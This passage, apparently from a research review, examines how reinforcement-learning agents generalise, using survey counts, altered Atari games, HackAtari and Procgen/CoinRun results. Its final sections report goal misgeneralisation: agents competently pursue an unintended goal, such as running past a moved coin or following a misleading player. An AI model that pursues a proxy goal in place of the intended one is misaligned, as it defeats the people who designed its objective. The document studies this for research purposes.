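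Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, so that seeds supply variety that nobody could design by hand while the researcher controls the factors under study. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a generator creates the floor layouts and the researcher can choose the visual appearance. *C-Procgen* (2023) later added adjustable parameters to all 16 Procgen games, so researchers can now run controlled experiments on a benchmark that was originally generated purely from seeds.

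### What the available environments vary

Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments for testing zero-shot generalisation. Of these, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. The counts overlap because most environments vary more than one of these. Ten vary only the observations and nine only the state, while none varies only the reward.

The survey's text names one environment that varies only the dynamics, a suite of simulated control tasks called RWRL, but its table lists RWRL as varying the state and reward too. The labels also involve some judgement. The table lists Minigrid as varying only the state, even though a new seed in its Fetch task can change the target, and so the reward.

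The imbalance arises because some kinds of variation take more work than others. Rearranging objects or recolouring a scene is easy in most simulators, but varying the dynamics requires a physics engine with adjustable parameters. To vary the reward, the designer must also find a way to tell the agent its goal. Kirk and colleagues found only one environment, the robot-manipulation suite CausalWorld, that made it easy to test all four kinds at once.

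These counts describe the field in the early 2020s, and researchers now have tests for both of the missing cases. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark keeps the reward fixed and varies only the dynamics. It can reverse motors, swap two control channels, or change ordinary quantities such as mass and gravity. For reward variation, Chapman and colleagues use two simulated robots that another group introduced in 2021 and the survey does not list. The context specifies how fast one robot should run and which way the other should go, and only the reward depends on it.

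### Which tests are harder

Kirk and colleagues propose a rough order of difficulty, adapted from work by Nan Rosemary Ke and colleagues. From easiest to hardest, it runs:

1. interpolation along an ordered factor, such as friction
2. new combinations involving an unordered factor, such as colour
3. extrapolation along an ordered factor
4. extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor, such as a colour absent from training

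They also expect a test to be harder if training included fewer contexts or narrower ranges, or if more factors take new values or appear in new combinations. They argue for this order but did not measure it. An ordinary policy, they reason, has no basis for responding correctly to a value it has never encountered, so extrapolation requires something extra, such as built-in assumptions or the ability to adapt during an episode.

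The survey considers changes in dynamics and reward harder than changes in state and observation, but it cites limited evidence for this. MuZero, a planning algorithm, greatly improved results on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games where states and observations vary. It was less impressive on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks with different rewards. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the change in reward was responsible.

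Measurements of dynamics variation support part of the order. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) trained agents on two simulated tasks. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and the context sets gravity and string length. In Walker, a two-legged figure must walk, and the context sets gravity and motor strength.

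The agents do not observe these values and have to infer them. A separate network, the context encoder, reads the recent observations and actions and summarises them in a short list of numbers. It learns to predict the next observation, so the list tends to capture gravity and other lasting influences on how things move. The rest of the agent receives the list along with its normal observations. The list keeps changing during testing as the agent gathers experience.

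The best version of this method for Ball-in-Cup achieved the following scores, where each score is the average of the middle half of the results:

| Test contexts | Observing positions and speeds | Observing images |
|---|---|---|
| Within the trained ranges | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| One factor inside its range, one outside | 0.683 | 0.603 |
| Outside the trained ranges | 0.372 | 0.273 |

Scores fell as the test moved away from training, as the proposed order predicts. The figures do not show exactly how much each additional factor lowered scores, because Röder and colleagues pooled results from contexts that varied one factor with results from contexts that varied both. They also did not test combinatorial interpolation separately. One of the two values in their mixed test is new, so that test does not measure whether an agent can recombine familiar values.

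The drop was much smaller in Walker, where the best version for that task scored 0.971 within the trained ranges and 0.781 outside them. In both tasks, training covered roughly 0.5 to 1.5 times the default value of every factor, and the tests went down to 0.1 times and up to 2 times. These published ranges do not support Röder and colleagues' explanation that the test values for motor strength were less extreme in Walker. The difference more likely comes from how much harder the changes make each task. For example, a string at a tenth of its normal length might make Ball-in-Cup difficult for any agent, however well it generalises.

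Agents given the true values did not always extrapolate better. In Ball-in-Cup with observations of positions and speeds, two versions that received the actual gravity and string length scored 0.227 and 0.278 outside the trained ranges, compared with 0.372 for the agent that had to infer them. Röder and colleagues suggest that the informed agents fitted the training values too closely. In Walker with image observations, however, an informed agent did slightly better, scoring 0.777 against 0.758.

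Extrapolation is not always harder than interpolation. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (2020) varied the dynamics of simulated robots and tested values between and beyond those used in training. Performance fell in both cases, and the results were so similar that the main text includes only those for extrapolation. A value just beyond the trained range may be closer to a training context than a value in the middle of a wide gap.

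Chapman and colleagues analyse the effect of distance mathematically. They train an agent in a single context, so it has no evidence of how the world changes from one context to another. They supply this information as equations for how quickly the next state and the reward change with the context. The algorithm uses these equations to turn each recorded step into an estimate of the same step in a nearby context.

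In Chapman and colleagues' simplest environment, the next state is the current state plus the action plus the context. If a step ended at 0.7 when the context was 0, the same step would have ended at 0.9 with a context of 0.2. This estimate is exact because the rule is a sum. For more complicated rules, they prove that the error in an action's estimated value grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context, so doubling the distance can quadruple the maximum error. The proof requires the rules to change smoothly, so it would not cover a motor that suddenly reverses direction.

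They compared this method with ordinary training in one context and with training on real samples from nearby contexts. On the robot that has to run at a specified speed, the new method and the real samples gave similar results, and both beat ordinary training at most target speeds. But ordinary training did best above a target speed of 2.6, so the ranking of the methods depended on the choice of test contexts.

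## Altered Atari games: new states within a known game

Researchers can test generalisation by changing one detail of a game that an agent already plays well, without needing a new game or even a new level. Atari games suit this test because deep reinforcement learning systems have passed human scores on all the standard ones, but usually only in the exact version they trained on.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid and earns points for crossing each line segment for the first time. Five enemies patrol the same lines, and touching one ends the episode. The game always starts from the same position and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so the same actions always produce the same game. The agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates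 the future reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

In one demonstration, Witty and colleagues filled in a single segment before the game began. This put the player slightly closer to completing the board and left everything else unchanged, but the trained agent's reward fell about tenfold.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues divide the states of a game according to how an agent could come to be in them:

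- On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy could reach from the normal start, but that this agent's policy does not.
- Unreachable states are valid states of the game that no policy can reach from the normal start.

A state is on-policy or reachable if its probability exceeds a small threshold. A state is valid if the game's rules determine what happens next, which excludes screens of random pixels. The board with one segment already filled at the first step is valid but unreachable, because filling a segment takes time and the enemies move meanwhile.

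Witty and colleagues consider unreachable states a better test of generalisation than off-policy states. In a small gridworld, an agent could visit every reachable state during training and store the right values in a table. It would then do well in off-policy states without generalising. An outside evaluator may also have no record of the agent's training, and so can't tell which off-policy states it has visited.

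To produce off-policy states, the researchers put the agent in situations that its own play would not have led to. They used three methods:

- **Random actions.** The agent plays normally for between 100 and 900 steps, then has to take 10 or 20 random actions before it resumes.
- **Human starts.** The agent takes over partway through a game that a person has been playing. Four people played 30 games each to supply these positions.
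- **Agent swaps.** The agent takes over from another trained agent, whose different network or training has led it elsewhere on the board.

Testing an agent on states it cannot reach through normal play requires changing the game itself. Witty and colleagues wrote their own copy of Amidar, called Intervenidar, in which they could directly edit the game's internal state, such as the positions of the player and enemies. The agent then sees an ordinary, correctly drawn screen showing a state it could not have encountered in the unaltered game.

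They call performance in off-policy states "interpolation" and performance in unreachable states "extrapolation". Kirk and colleagues' survey uses these terms differently, to describe how test values relate to trained ones. An unreachable state can be a new combination of entirely familiar values, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. For example, the agent has probably seen a given segment filled during training, and it has certainly seen the opening positions of the player and enemies, but never both together.

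The table classifies the five edits in the survey's terms, assuming that training covered most of the board. The last column gives the reward of control agents, which trained in the altered game, as a percentage of the baseline.

| Edit before the game starts | Relation to training | Control agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fill one to four segments | New combination | 77% |
| Start the player elsewhere | New combination | 90% |
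| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | New combination | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | Extrapolation (training always had five) | 14% |
| Add a line segment | Extrapolation (the layout never varied) | 94% |

### Results in Amidar

The ordinary agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started elsewhere. It mostly stood still, and often had not crossed a single segment by the time the episode ended. The control agents, which used the same kind of network, earned most of the usual reward in these versions, so the changes had not made the game much harder.

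Both of these edits create new combinations of familiar values, so the agent lacked systematicity in a basic sense. The result conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' proposed order of difficulty, which ranks new combinations as easier than extrapolation. The comparison is loose, however, because there is no common scale for comparing a filled segment with a missing enemy.

The control for removed enemies is hard to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, yet the agent trained in this version scored only 14% of the baseline. Its training may have failed, in which case its score is a poor guide to what an agent can achieve in this version.

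The agent's value estimates did not reflect these failures. In the normal game, its errors in predicting future reward were small and centred on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, it always overestimated future reward, and it tended to earn the least in the conditions where it overestimated most.

Witty and colleagues also tried to train more general agents. Shrinking some layers of the network helped, and stopping training early helped slightly. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward from human starts and in all five kinds of unreachable state.

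These results come from one game, Amidar, and one family of algorithms. Amidar has no randomness and a fixed start, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. The results may therefore overstate how brittle deep Q-networks usually are.

### Why exploration can help in states it never reaches

Random opening actions lead only to reachable states, so it is not obvious why they should help in unreachable ones. *Explore-Go* proposed an explanation, and *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

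In one example, an agent starts at the tip of one arm of a small cross-shaped grid and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour. If the background is blue when the agent starts at the top, an agent that always takes the shortest route sees blue only when it should move down. It can therefore learn "blue means down" and ignore its position. This rule doesn't help when the background is a colour the agent has never seen.

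The agent can also step from the tip of one arm to the next. If it explores, it will visit all four arms against a blue background and find that the right action varies with its position even though the colour stays the same. A rule based on position also works against a new background colour, which the agent can't reach by exploring because none of its actions change the background. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this exploration to data augmentation, in which researchers add altered copies of training examples to teach a network what to ignore.

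The method, also called Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from where those steps leave it, and it learns only from this second part of the episode. In the cross-shaped grid, the agent explored by taking up to eight random actions, much like the random openings in Amidar. An ordinary agent mastered the four training contexts but did not reliably handle new colours, while the agent trained with Explore-Go did significantly better.

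On Procgen, a separate policy trained to seek novelty did the exploring. Test performance did not clearly change in 11 of the 16 games, possibly improved in three and possibly declined in two. The researchers suspected that the exploring policy had not reached enough new situations.

Weltevrede and colleagues later found that generalisation depends on more than the amount of exploration. They used Four Rooms, a gridworld in which the agent must pass through doorways to reach a goal. Adding random steps to a deep Q-network's stored experience improved its test performance slightly but made its value estimates less accurate. Estimating the value of an exploratory step accurately requires data on the rewards the agent's own policy would earn afterwards, and exploration seldom follows that policy long enough to provide it. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy after exploring, which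 provides this data.

An agent that explored throughout training covered more of the environment than the agent using Explore-Go, but its value estimates were worse and it generalised less well. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not prove that more accurate value estimates caused the better generalisation. Explore-Go also improved test performance in a first-person 3D maze, so its benefits are not limited to small grids.

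Exploration can reduce a correlation in an agent's training data only if the agent can reach states where the correlation fails. In the Atari game Pong, a computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height in almost every state, whatever the agent does. A researcher has to change the opponent to separate the two heights.

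### HackAtari: easier versions of familiar games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made this change and many others. The source code of the original Atari games is not public, so their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, it reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stays still until the agent returns the ball.

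Earlier studies often tested agents on harder versions of a game, where a lower score might only reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on versions they expected people to find no harder than the original. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs towards her child, another removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her.

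HackAtari includes more than 200 variations. The study tested 32 of them, according to its detailed list, although the main text gives 30. They cover 17 games, with one to four variations each.

The researchers compared six agents that learn from screen pixels. Four are versions of the deep Q-network: the original DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN. The others are PPO, which adjusts its policy directly in small steps, and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. They also tested object-centric agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the full image. None of the agents trained on the variations.

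The table shows scores in the original game and then in the altered one. The human scores come from a separate study that Blüml and colleagues ran with non-experts.

| Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops moving | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
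| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields shift three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |

Blüml and colleagues summarise each result as a performance change, which is the percentage change in an agent's margin over random play from the original game to the altered one. In Pong, a random agent scores −20.6, and DQN's margin over it fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%.

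IMPALA held up best among the pixel-based agents. Its average across the altered games stayed above the level of expert human players, even though its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Its average could stay that high because it started far above human level in some games. The researchers suggest several features of its training that might explain its advantage, but did not test them separately.

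SCoBots, which chooses its actions with a decision tree, had the smallest overall drop of the object-centric agents, at about 20%. Colour changes largely did not affect these agents, but most failed when the gameplay changed. All of them scored zero in the safe version of Kangaroo.

Some simplifications helped some agents. In StarGunner, a shooting game, one variation keeps certain enemies still. DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, while PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Large drops were much more common than gains, but given these exceptions, Blüml and colleagues overstate the result when they write that agents "systematically" lose performance on simpler tasks.

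Later work has found similar drops. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games, and most rule changes lowered their scores, including changes that made a game easier. HackAtari is also still in use. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games and tests them on HackAtari's variations.

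### The comparison with people

A change that designers consider a simplification might still make a game harder for players, so Blüml and colleagues tested their simplifications on people. They describe a study of 128 participants, though the paper elsewhere gives 134 and 160. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. None was a professional player, and high scores earned a bonus of up to £3.

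People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars chased the player constantly, and noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. The study therefore controls for difficulty, at least for human players, which makes the agents' failures more surprising than if people had also done much worse.

The human experiment does not control for practice, because every participant played the altered game last. Participants had little or no experience with the games and could keep improving during the final session, while the agents' networks stayed frozen. A second group that played the original game in both scored sessions would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

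The performance change also favours players who start with low scores. In Pong, people improved from 5.4 to 8.4 points above random play, a gain of 55%. They were still losing heavily, and their score of −12 was not far above DQN's −15. In Boxing, people scored below a random agent in both versions, but the formula gives them a gain of 53% because they were slightly closer to the random score in the second. These figures are poor evidence that people had mastered a skill and then transferred it.

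Frostbite is a more convincing example. People scored 7,540 in the altered game, far more than in the original, while DQN, PPO and IMPALA all scored under 200. The human study supports the claim that agents lose more of their original performance than people do, even though IMPALA outscored people in 5 of the 15 altered games, including Pong and Space Invaders.

Witty and colleagues trained control agents in the altered game, which shows whether the same algorithm could have learned to play it well. Human players' success does not show what an agent could learn from pixels and points alone, because people bring other experience, such as knowing that a parked car will not run them over. A study with both human and agent controls could distinguish a change that is hard for the algorithm from one that is only unfamiliar to the trained policy.

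### From a lower score to a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, meaning features that predicted reward in training but not in the altered game. They reason that an agent that had learned what matters in a game should do at least as well when the game becomes easier, but these agents did worse.

Pong best supports this conclusion. Earlier research had identified a likely shortcut, the opponent's vertical position, and found that hiding the opponent lowered agents' scores. The altered game breaks the link between the opponent's position and the ball's but leaves the ball as informative as before, so an agent that followed the ball should have been able to keep returning it.

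Even here, the lower score might be due to unfamiliarity rather than the shortcut. The agent had never seen the ball approach while the opponent stood still in the wrong place, and an unfamiliar image can disrupt a network without any particular feature being responsible. A more direct test would keep the ball's path the same, place the opponent at different heights and measure where the agent moves its paddle. If the paddle followed the opponent, that would reveal the shortcut, while erratic movement would be better explained by unfamiliarity.

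The Amidar agent's failure to move on a slightly altered board is similarly ambiguous. Witty and colleagues compared states by the activity they produced in the last layer of the agent's network, and found that the states where the agent did worst were also the furthest from its training states. This suggests that those states were unfamiliar to the network, but it does not identify a feature that the agent had wrongly relied on.

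In Freeway, IMPALA and PPO ranked in opposite order under two ways of stopping the cars. In the version shown in the table above, IMPALA scored 35 and PPO scored 8. In the other version, labelled "stop all cars edge", IMPALA scored 11 and PPO scored 39. A policy that waits for a moving car to pass might wait forever beside a parked one, yet cross easily if the car has stopped out of the way. That could explain PPO's results but not IMPALA's. The two agents evidently fail for different reasons, which we can't identify from a single score.

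An agent's score can also drop because the alteration removed its source of points. In Kangaroo, players score by punching monkeys as well as by collecting fruit and reaching the child, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents favour killing enemies over rescuing the child. Removing the monkeys removes those points. Delfosse and colleagues' sample code for this change replaces the routine that controls the monkeys with one that always adds zero to the score.

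An agent that learned to punch monkeys may have understood the original reward. Its score of zero shows that it had not also learned to reach the child, which a human player would take to be the point of the game. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to rescue the child, but it arises from the behaviour the reward encouraged and is not evidence that the agent misread the screen.

### Sorting the variations by what they change

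Averaging over all the variations combines several kinds of generalisation. In the survey's terms, they fall roughly into these groups:

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Observation | The player's boxer turns red; all the cars in Freeway turn black |
| State | The boxers swap starting positions; Ms. Pac-Man has a different maze; the shields in Space Invaders shift |
| Dynamics | The opponent in Pong stops moving; the cars in Freeway stop |
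| Reward, along with something else | The monkeys in Kangaroo disappear; the banks in Bank Heist pay more and police cars chase the player |

From the agent's point of view, an opponent's behaviour belongs to the dynamics, because it helps determine which state follows each action. Some variations fit more than one category. In a Frostbite variation, for example, the ice floes line up and stop moving, which changes both the layout and the dynamics.

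Boxing shows why the groups need separate scores. The study made two changes, one to the colour of the player's boxer and one to the starting positions. One object-centric agent was a version of PPO that takes only binary masks as input, which are images that mark where the objects are.

| Agent | Original | Red boxer | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 94 | −3 | 94 |
| PPO with pixels | 99 | −1 | 57 |
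| PPO with binary masks | 96 | 96 | −65 |

IMPALA handled the new positions perfectly but failed when the colour changed. The agent with masks did the reverse, and its success with the colour change is unsurprising because masks contain no colour. Averaging the scores on the two altered versions would give about 46 for IMPALA and 16 for the agent with masks, which would make IMPALA look like the better generaliser and hide each agent's complete failure on one kind of change.

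Changes to the reward distort the average in another way. In one variation of Asterix, a random agent's score rises from 219 to 2,063, so points are evidently easier to earn. IMPALA's score rises from 3,543 to 240,218 and people's from 1,358 to 20,384, but some of this increase may come from the scoring. Subtracting the random score does not correct for this, because if every item became worth ten times as much, an agent that played as before would still show a performance change of +900%.

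Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to visuals, dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing simplifications from harder variations.

Sorting the tests by what changes doesn't show how far each one is from training. Most of the HackAtari variations introduce something the agent has never seen, such as a red boxer or a stationary opponent, so they are weak tests of systematicity. Delfosse and colleagues' software lets researchers combine modifications freely, which would allow a more direct test. An agent could train on Pong with a slower ball and on Pong with a smaller paddle, then play with both changes at once.

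## CoinRun: unseen levels and a moved coin

CoinRun generates a new level from every random seed, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. Atari agents play the same few screens repeatedly, so researchers have to alter the game to find out what the agents have learned. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must practise on before it can handle unseen ones (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

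CoinRun is a platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, but much simpler. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only coin is at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles in between. Touching a monster or obstacle ends the episode. Collecting the coin also ends the episode and is the only source of reward. The agent has 1,000 steps to reach the coin.

### How many levels an agent needs

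Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new random level every episode, about two million levels in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps with PPO. The researchers compared a small image network, common in earlier Atari work, with the deeper network designed for IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
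|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000, the deeper network's gap was below 2 points, while the small network's was still 12. The small network needed 16,000 levels to get below 2 points, and about a third of that reduction came from a lower training score rather than a higher test score.

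The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues built for comparison, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared with 128,000 training mazes.

The researchers then fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried four kinds of regularisation, methods that discourage a network from fitting its training examples too closely. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), covered random rectangles of the image with random colours, and rescaled the network's internal activity (batch normalisation). All four helped, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining three was only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same weakness.

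Making agents act more randomly during training helped most, although these agents also trained for twice as many steps as those with the weight penalty. The result is consistent with Amidar, where random opening moves also helped.

### Procgen, then and now

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Across these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Repeating the training on many sets of levels for every new algorithm took too much computation, so the researchers recommended one training-set size for each difficulty setting. In the hard setting, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. In the easy setting, which has become the usual choice, it trains on 200 levels for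 25 million steps. Both settings test agents on the full range of levels.

Cobbe and colleagues chose a training set size near the point where generalisation begins, to leave room for better algorithms to show an improvement. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where completing one level led to the next, much as in an Atari game. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

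Researchers still use the protocol and still find the gap. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on the first 200 levels of each game and tests on the levels after them. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significant differences between PPO's training and test performance in all 16 games.

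Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers adjust the protocol. In the hard setting, *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses eight games, 500 levels and 50 million steps, while *Impoola* (2025) uses all 16 games and 1,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points. Keshari (2026) tested PPO agents after 8 million steps on 200 easy levels, about a third of the usual amount of training. They averaged 5.72 points on unseen levels, but only 3.57 when they always took their most probable action. Random play averaged 3.28.

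More training does not necessarily improve performance on new levels. In Heist, a maze game with locks and keys, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged a return of 6.94 on their training levels, well above the 3.54 of random play, but their return on unseen levels had not changed.

Keshari also explains that the bottom of Procgen's standard scoring scale is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked, so that it cannot see the game. In CoinRun, this score is about 5 out of 10, so an agent can reach the coin in roughly half of the easy levels without seeing anything.

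### What more levels cannot reveal

A new seed changes many things at once, so the cause of a low score on unseen levels is unclear. A high score is also ambiguous, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

An agent could therefore succeed by following either of two rules, "reach the coin" or "go right". Because the generator always puts the coin in the same place, both rules earn the same reward in every training and test level. They produce the same generalisation gap, and adding more levels cannot distinguish them.

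Moving the coin separates the rules. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random but reachable position. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. When they did collect it, they had usually run into it on the way.

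Koch and colleagues next trained agents with the coin at a random position in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Moving it in 2% of levels cut this failure to about a third of its original rate. This shows that the algorithm and network could learn to pursue the coin, so the original agents did not fail because they could not see or reach it.

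### Collecting the coin by accident

The coin often lies on the route to the end, so an agent that ignores it will still collect it in many levels. Researchers need to know how many before they can interpret a score.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

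In some of the other 40.87% of levels, the agent died or got stuck before it reached the coin. Koch and colleagues therefore counted these levels separately from those where the agent reached the end without the coin.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and tested the same agent again. Its average reward was nearly identical, so seeing the coin had made almost no difference. This is a better and more direct control than the script because the agent is equally skilled at surviving in both conditions.

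### Right, or to the wall?

Every level ends in a wall, so an agent that goes right might have learned either to head for the wall or to keep moving right. To tell these rules apart, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so its behaviour fits "move right" better than "reach the wall".

PPO also trains a second output, the critic, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy, but the agent does not use them to choose actions. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before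 the agent reached the wall and passed through it.

The critic had thus learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Neither depended on the coin, even though the coin had been the only source of reward. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

These tests give stronger evidence of which rule the agent learned than the Pong test with a stationary opponent does. In Pong, the score might have fallen only because the screen was unfamiliar. In CoinRun, the agent still acts competently in the altered levels, and its behaviour in each one fits one rule and contradicts another.

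### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the test, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little more training would enable it to do the task well. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and the network need not contain any representation of a goal.

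The definition excludes agents that stop working. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world. In training, another player often showed it the order, and it learned to follow that player. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the other player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points. It scored far worse than random play, and an agent that stood still would have lost no points.

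Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a badly designed reward. CoinRun's reward is what its designers intended, and an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

### A new state, a new task or a new combination?

Moving the coin is state variation in Kirk and colleagues' survey, because the coin's position is part of an episode's starting state. Jumping works as before, and the coin looks the same. The reward rule is also unchanged, so this is not strictly a new task. It seems like one only if we take the original task to be reaching the end of the level, which the reward never measured.

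How far the test is from training depends on how one describes a level. If a level is described by the coin's position, any position other than the far right is extrapolation, because training covered only the far right. If it is described by the objects around the character, the test is a new combination, because the agent has seen the coin and the middle of many levels, but never the coin in the middle of a level. The second description is closer to what the agent observes in the original game, because the image is always centred on the character.

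An agent that collected the moved coin would therefore have shown a modest kind of systematicity. Failure is weaker evidence against systematicity, because nothing in training indicated that the coin mattered apart from its position. Similarly, the SCAN network had seen "jump" only in isolation, so nothing in its training showed how the word combined with others.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, averaging their results over ten training runs. When the coin was always at the end of the level during training, their agent also ran past coins placed in the middle. Spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level.

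Measured by the coin's position, that is extrapolation over four-fifths of the level. It was apparently not very hard here, although the survey expects extrapolation to be harder than handling a new combination. Once training had separated the coin from the end of the level, the agent learned a rule that worked at any distance. In this case, the distance between test and training mattered less than whether training favoured the right rule.

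### Was the test fair?

The agent's training was equally consistent with both rules, so it could not have determined which one the designers meant. Koch and colleagues concede that expecting it to choose the coin may therefore seem unreasonable. They argue that this ambiguity is the problem, because complex environments are likely to contain many features that correlate with reward in training but not later.

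The reply is correct about CoinRun. The moved coin shows which rule the training process favours when the evidence fits more than one, but it does not show a defect in the agent's ability to learn from evidence. The result is still useful because designers can rarely list every feature that happens to stay constant during training.

The reply is less convincing when training does contain evidence against the wrong rule. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields earn nothing but destroy any monster that touches the agent. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them and learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Their training had rewarded apples and not shields, but favouring shields had worked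 well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

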